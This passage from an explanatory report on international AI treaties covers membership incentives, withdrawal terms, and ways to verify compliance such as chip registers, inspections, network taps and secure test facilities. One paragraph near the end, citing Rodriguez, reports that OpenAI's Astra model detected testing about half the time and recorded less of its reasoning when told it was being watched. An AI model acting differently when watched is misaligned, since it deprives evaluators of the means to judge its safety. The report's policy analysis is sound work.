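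A fifth state can see that the four will carry on without it. It gets 4 × 3 = 12 if it stays out and would get only 5 × 3 − 10 = 5 if it joined, so it stays out. The remaining five do the same, and the ten states together get 80 instead of the 200 they would get if all of them joined. A treaty of five would be unstable because any member could leave and get 12 instead of 5 while the other four continued.

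If each member now restricts trade with outsiders, each outsider loses 2 per member. The table gives the results. A state will join if a member gets more in the next row down than the state gets outside in the current row.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets without penalties | Each outsider gets with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| 5 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
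| 6 | 18 − 10 = 8 | 18 | 18 − 12 = 6 |
| 9 | 27 − 10 = 17 | 27 | 27 − 18 = 9 |
| 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 | No outsiders | No outsiders |

The fifth state now gets 4 outside and 5 inside, so it joins. The sixth gets 5 outside and 8 inside. The advantage of joining grows with each new member, until the tenth state gets 9 outside and 20 inside. Once every state has joined, no trade is restricted and no one incurs a penalty.

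With a weaker penalty, a treaty may be stable at full membership but unable to grow from a small start. If the penalty is 1 per member, a fifth state gets 12 − 4 = 8 by staying out and 5 by joining, so the treaty stays at four. If all ten states were members, one that left would fall from 20 to 27 − 9 = 18, so none would leave. Drafters can deal with this by requiring nine ratifications before the treaty enters into force. No state then risks restraining itself in a small group, and the tenth joins by choice.

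The threat of penalties also has to be believable. Suppose a member loses half a point for each outsider it stops trading with. Four members that cut off six outsiders would lose 3 points each and fall from 2 to −1, so they would probably not carry out the threat.

The least realistic assumption for AI is that the states are identical. Restraint by the United States or China would change the risk far more than restraint by a country without a frontier developer.

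The Montreal Protocol took account of such differences. To take effect, it needed 11 ratifications from parties that together represented at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could use shares of computing power in the same way, but the American share is so large that this would probably give the United States a veto. Naming the states that must ratify is riskier still. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 listed states and is still not in force.

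### Changing the terms and leaving

If the parties to the Montreal Protocol fail to reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every party without new ratifications. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to change its compute threshold. The MIRI draft allows faster changes, because the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

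A treaty can weaken even if nobody breaks it. Gan imagines two rivals that freeze their most advanced models while their stocks of chips keep growing. At first, the country behind would need 12 months of full-speed work to catch up with the frozen leader. After two years, it would have far more computing power and would need less than six months, leaving the leader less time to react to cheating.

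In this example, deterring a secret advance costs more than the pause is worth after about 19 months. Matched safety research by both sides would extend that to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to about 32. These dates depend on invented values and on computing power that doubles every six months, but the mechanism is plausible. A pause on training should therefore also limit the growth of chip stocks, or schedule a renegotiation before deterrence costs more than the pause is worth.

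Drafters must also decide when the limits should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none set out criteria for when it should end. Finke suggests imposing limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out what would make further development safe. Governments would then not have to agree on a definition of safety before they sign. But companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the period preparing to race.

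Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing, because a country outside the treaty might suddenly obtain enough chips to compete. The fastest developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months, so members might need to leave as quickly. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice because they worry about what the departing member might do. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its larger groups of chips, and it could still face attack afterwards. Few governments would accept such terms unless they already shared MIRI's view of the danger from AI.

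### Is a treaty without the United States and China worth having?

If neither country joined, the remaining members could influence them mainly through their own markets, territory and place in the chip industry.

A group of countries could set conditions for access to its market, as the EU does, but refusing a frontier model also hurts the countries that refuse it. European organisations needed Anthropic's Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out in *Access is Not Safety*, and the American order of June cut off their access. A treaty that kept such models out of Europe would do similar damage by choice. In Barrett's terms, the penalty hurts the countries imposing it so much that the threat is hard to believe. Conditions that a developer can easily meet, such as showing test results to a member's institute or reporting incidents, are more credible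 than a ban.

Members could also set conditions for data centres on their territory. In 2025 OpenAI announced large projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, and both countries later signed the Call for Control. Developers could respond by training elsewhere, so the conditions would work best in countries whose electricity developers most need.

Control of chip-making looks like the strongest lever. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japanese companies supply other essential equipment, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Together, these suppliers could slow American and Chinese developers.

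Using this leverage would be dangerous, however, because ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington influence over where they go, and Taiwan and Japan depend on the United States for their defence. The effect would also be slow, because existing chips would keep working. The threat might help these governments win a seat in negotiations, but it is hard to imagine them carrying it out against their main ally.

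Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest that middle-sized economies pool their chips, energy and researchers to build frontier models. An alternative supplier would make it easier for these countries to refuse an American model, and would give a treaty among them a serious developer to regulate, but it would also add a competitor to the AI race. Europe has only about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and nobody has yet shown that the newest methods for training a model across distant data centres work for the largest models.

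The worst outcome would be a treaty that limited training only in countries that do little of it. Such a treaty could restrain Mistral AI in France while OpenAI and DeepSeek continued training, and let governments claim they had dealt with the problem. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, warns that a treaty without China would become a "Western club" and prompt China to form a rival bloc with its own standards. The article argues that middle powers should build something that both the US and China can join later.

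A smaller treaty without the main developers' governments could still be useful if it covered what its members buy, host and report, and left limits on training until those governments joined. Members could agree to share incident reports, accept one another's test results, and require the same evidence from any company that sells them a frontier model. Developers would then face one set of requirements instead of a different set in each country, which would give them a reason to cooperate even if their governments stayed out. The treaty would not stop a dangerous training run in California or Hangzhou, but its members would know more about the models they depend on.

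## How could compliance with an AI treaty be checked?

A treaty about incident reports and market access can rely largely on what its members disclose. A treaty limiting AI training would need inspections, because a government that complied while its rival cheated might permanently lose its lead. Most proposals have inspectors measure compute.

### Why compute is the thing to count

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for months. These chips are easier to track than anything else a developer needs. Stored data and algorithms take up very little space, and electricity has many other uses, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

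The chips also come from few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for checking AI agreements, says that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that frontier chips need. The chips use a lot of power, with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s drawing about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night.

An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run kept it 40% busy, it would complete about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 32,000 such chips for 90 days.

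That number will fall as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it will halve three times in two years, and about 4,000 chips will then be enough to produce the same ability. The table compares that rate with a slower one.

| Time from now | Chips needed if compute halves every 8 months | Chips needed if compute halves every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
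| Today | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 year | 11,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 years | 1,400 | 4,000 |

The eight-month rate is an assumption, close to the estimate in the MIRI draft, which works out to a halving about every seven and a half months. The rate could slow, or speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. Faster chips also reduce the number needed. About 11,000 chips with three times the speed could do today's run.

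### From a declaration to a finding

Suppose a treaty requires approval for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Larkfield, the imaginary London company, owns 100,000 of these chips at two sites. It tells the treaty's inspectors how many chips it has, where they are and what it used them for over the past 90 days. It says it used all of them to answer customers' questions.

The inspectors pick some chips at random and compare their serial numbers with a register. This confirms that Larkfield still has the chips, but not what they were used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early, detailed design for monitoring how chips are used. Built-in software on each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the chip's memory, which holds part of the model during training. The company would keep a full record of every training run. When inspectors found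 a fingerprint, the company would have to produce the record that explained it, and re-running part of the training would test whether the record was true.

Suppose 32,000 of Larkfield's chips had trained an unapproved model. Each chip the inspectors picked would have a 32% chance of carrying the evidence, so examining six chips would give them about a 90% chance of catching Larkfield (1 − 0.68⁶). If the run had used only 4,000 chips, they would need to examine 57 for the same chance. Both figures assume that the fingerprints are reliable and that the inspectors know about every chip Larkfield owns.

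Shavit estimated that if the world had 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips, which would roughly double Shavit's figure to 470, still a modest number by the standards of arms control.

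The last step is to decide whether there was a violation. A fingerprint that doesn't match may mean Larkfield cheated or a chip made an error. An agreement that treated every technical fault as a violation would soon collapse, but if companies could blame every mismatch on a fault, the checks would deter nobody. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious part, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the chips involved. Governments would decide on any penalty.

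To clear Larkfield completely, inspectors must establish that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that the known chips did nothing else on a large scale, and that no hidden data centre exists. Baker and colleagues note that a cheat will exploit whichever of these the inspectors check least well.

### Six layers of checking

Researchers propose several overlapping methods, so that one can catch what another misses.

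| Layer | What it measures | Readiness | Cost in secrecy and intrusion | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it is | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones | Low; shows the size and location of data centres | Chips that left the factory before tracking began, and smuggled chips |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there, and whether they are running | Usable now for simple checks | Medium to high; foreign inspectors enter sensitive sites | Undeclared sites |
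| Features built into chips | What a chip computed | Years away at the standard rivals would need | Low if the feature is secure, severe if it is not | Design flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture |
| Monitoring of network traffic | Data that passes between chips or leaves the building | Designs and early components | High without strong protection for the data | Activity that the monitored connections do not reveal |
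| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | Could begin now | Low to medium; staff might reveal unrelated secrets | Small, loyal teams |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can discover, including from satellites | In use | High; rivals spy on each other and can rarely share the proof | Small sites |

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations. The difficulty is registering older chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million untraced. That is 30 times as many as the 10²⁶ run needs, although there is no sign that anyone has gathered them in one place.

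Smuggling adds to the gap. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The US Congress is considering a partial remedy, the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported chips. A House committee passed it in 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. A treaty could use the same technology, but China would hardly trust a register that only Washington controlled. In 2025, China rebuked Nvidia after American lawmakers suggested tracking chips and disabling them remotely, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

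Inspection works best when the rule is simple. An inspector can confirm that a data centre is switched off without learning anything about the models inside. It is harder to tell whether a running data centre is training a model or serving customers. Software that classifies computing work from power use and similar signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the operators cooperated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no systematic test of such software against an operator trying to mislead it.

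Finding an undeclared data centre is probably the hardest task. In one open study, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. The 32,000 chips in the worked example draw about 32 MW. If the computing power needed for the same ability halves every eight months, as assumed, it would take less than 10 MW after about 13 months and only 4 MW after two years. Stricter limits are even easier to evade, because fewer chips are needed to exceed them. The MIRI draft would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, which about 320 of these chips could complete in 90 days.

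Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could be concealed, although this would be difficult for the largest. They also warned that their 10 MW figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, a treaty with a low threshold could not depend on satellites. Its members would have to find most existing chips when they joined and track new ones from the factory onwards.

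### Devices in and around the chips

A chip that kept a reliable record of its own work would give inspectors the most precise evidence. One proposed meter would take up less than 1% of the space on an H100, but it would be hard to secure against a government that has the chip in its own building. Baker and colleagues report that Intel and AMD learned of 55 flaws in their chips' security features in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips had them.

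Network monitoring could be quicker to introduce, because inspectors can add devices to existing data centres. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Naci Cankaya, describes devices that copy the traffic on network cables and turn it into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data but don't reveal it. Inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they choose a few at random, and the company must feed the matching data into an isolated computer that reports an agreed piece of information, such as whether an approved model did the work.

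Cankaya's targets are for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors and to take weeks or months to install, but nobody has yet met them in a working frontier data centre. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya calls for pilot projects and for evidence that factories could make enough of the devices. A first demonstration need not be expensive, since *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) estimates that developing a device for a data centre's external connections would cost roughly as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Full coverage would be a larger job, because precise monitoring may need one device per chip, or millions in total, as Baker and colleagues expect.

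### What employees and spies can add

People who work on AI could provide evidence long before verification devices are ready. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, and those lists leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. A secret programme of that size would have to keep hundreds of people quiet. A treaty could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, rewards for true reports and protection from retaliation. The United States may protect AI whistleblowers even without a treaty. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that such protection could win large majorities in both parties.

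How well this would work is uncertain. A government could choose a small group and watch it closely, and whistleblowers face much greater danger in some countries than in others. AI could also weaken this layer by doing more of the research, leaving fewer people who know what a company is training.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, and international nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from them. But an agency that reveals its evidence may expose its source, so other members of the treaty may have to take an accusation on trust. Smaller countries would depend on what the United States or China chose to tell them.

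### Every check can leak something

An ideal check would prove that a rival is obeying the rules and reveal nothing else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, stresses this because AI companies and governments hold extremely valuable secrets. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Arms inspectors faced a milder version of this problem during the Cold War, because knowing where a missile was did not enable the other side to build one.

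In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. They settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests. *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a technical finding. How much doubt a government will accept about compliance with an AI treaty will likewise depend on how dangerous it thinks unrestrained AI development is.

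The most promising way to check compliance is to let a lot of information into a secure facility and almost none out. Baker and colleagues describe a small computing centre guarded by both sides. The inspectors supply and protect the computers, so they can trust the result. The company's side controls the exits and checks that only the agreed result leaves, perhaps a single "pass" or "fail". A company could then submit a model for testing without giving the inspectors a copy.

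Supporters sometimes call such systems "trustless", but Friedman rejects the word in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Governments would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He is right about the word, but arms control has never removed the need for trust. A good system reduces the number of things each side must take on faith and lets it check some of the others by sampling.

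Some of the devices could help enforce a treaty as well as monitor compliance. For example, a chip could be designed to work only while it holds a valid licence. But whoever issued the licences could cripple another country's AI industry in a crisis, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. China's reaction to the idea of Nvidia chips that can be disabled remotely suggests that it would demand at least this safeguard.

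### Capability thresholds need tests as well

A count of operations measures how much computation went into a model, but not whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent or whether the developer tested it properly. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board includes both capability and testing in its definition of AI verification, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. If a treaty's duties begin at a capability threshold, someone must evaluate the model and the other parties must believe the result.

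Compliance with an AI treaty would be harder to check than compliance with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that had an identical first stage, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. A model's weights give off no such signal, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) explains, so inspectors would have to see how the model behaves.

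Models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected testing about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Perfect chip records would not have helped, because nobody doubted which model the testers were examining.

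Compute records can establish that the model under test is the one the company trained and sells, and that no stronger model exists on the declared chips. Without them, a company could submit a weaker model. An evaluation is still needed to measure what the model can do, because inspectors could learn little about its dangers from its size and history alone.

### Could the safety institutes be the inspectors?

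The institutes are better suited to testing models than to counting chips. Their staff know how to draw out a model's abilities, and they have learned from the Network's joint exercises how easily two teams can get different scores from the same model. UK AISI has also tested the secrecy technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which works on privacy, using security features in existing chips to run confidential safety evaluations. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined government could probably defeat the current versions of those features, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure works between partners but not that it would work between rivals.

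Before any treaty exists, the institutes could agree on the tests for one capability threshold and try running them in a computing centre that two governments guard together. They could also pay outside experts to attack the monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues list the institutes among the possible funders and partners for such research.

Physical inspection requires different skills from model testing and many more people. Japan's institute has a tenth of the staff that Shavit estimated a world inspectorate would need. Visiting data centres, checking serial numbers and tracking chips from the factory look more like the work of nuclear inspectors. Krawec (2026) compares nuclear inspectors' methods with the needs of AI in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. A treaty could give these tasks to a new agency and have it ask the institutes to test models.

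The institutes' lack of neutrality may be a bigger obstacle than their staffing. US CAISI is part of a government that would itself be inspected, so China would have little reason to accept its findings on a Chinese model, and the US would probably view a Chinese institute's findings the same way. Joint US-Chinese teams could run the same agreed tests on both countries' models. That would give China a reason to join technical work it now takes no part in, though both governments would also have to show each other how they test models for weapons-related capabilities.

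### Ready now, ready soon, or already too late?

Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, says in Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States lacks the technology to confirm with confidence that China had complied with a pause. The blogger David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, agrees that the new verification tools are not ready, and says a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

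These judgements leave room for some verification now. Inspectors could confirm that a known data centre was idle, and they could interview its staff. But they have no reliable way to verify that a data centre still serving customers is not training anything forbidden. This matters a great deal politically, because shutting down a company's whole business costs far more than stopping one training run. Better tools would reduce the cost of complying with a treaty and make it harder to break.

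Estimates of how long verification tools will take to develop differ widely, partly because they concern different equipment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, allows one or two years for verification technology in its plan for an agreement between the US and China (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). One estimate is that features built into new chips might take five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy. Devices that inspectors can add to existing data centres are more likely to be ready in time. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress want the US government to speed up this research now, even though they are unsure that slowing AI development would be worthwhile (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). That is sensible, since the research costs little compared with the data centres and does not oblige anyone to sign a treaty.

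The most serious doubt is whether verification can keep up as training needs less compute. The AI Futures Project assumes it will take about ten years before developers can use compute that nobody can track. Its plan would track 98.5% of chips, but the other 1.5% of today's stock is about 300,000 chips, more than nine times what the 10²⁶ run needs. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, an ability that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 100 in five and a half years, the earliest that verification features could be widespread in chips. Such a long extrapolation is unreliable, but the rate would have to slow a great deal to change the conclusion.

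Baker and colleagues accept that no system can keep a fixed level of ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. Growth in training compute helps with that aim. The compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If that continued for two years, a frontier run would use sixteen times as much compute and need more than 500,000 of today's chips. A run that large would be easier to detect, although it would also become easier to hide the training of models that only matched the previous year's abilities.

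How long verification can work depends on the kind of treaty. A duty to declare the largest training runs could remain enforceable for years. A permanent ban on reaching a certain ability would become harder to check every year, and a halt would add another problem because frontier runs would stop growing while the compute needed to break the ban kept falling. *Proving the Negative* considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large runs in advance and accept monitoring of them but could continue development. This advance warning would appeal most to governments that doubt a small lead would last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have good reason to refuse, however well the monitoring worked.
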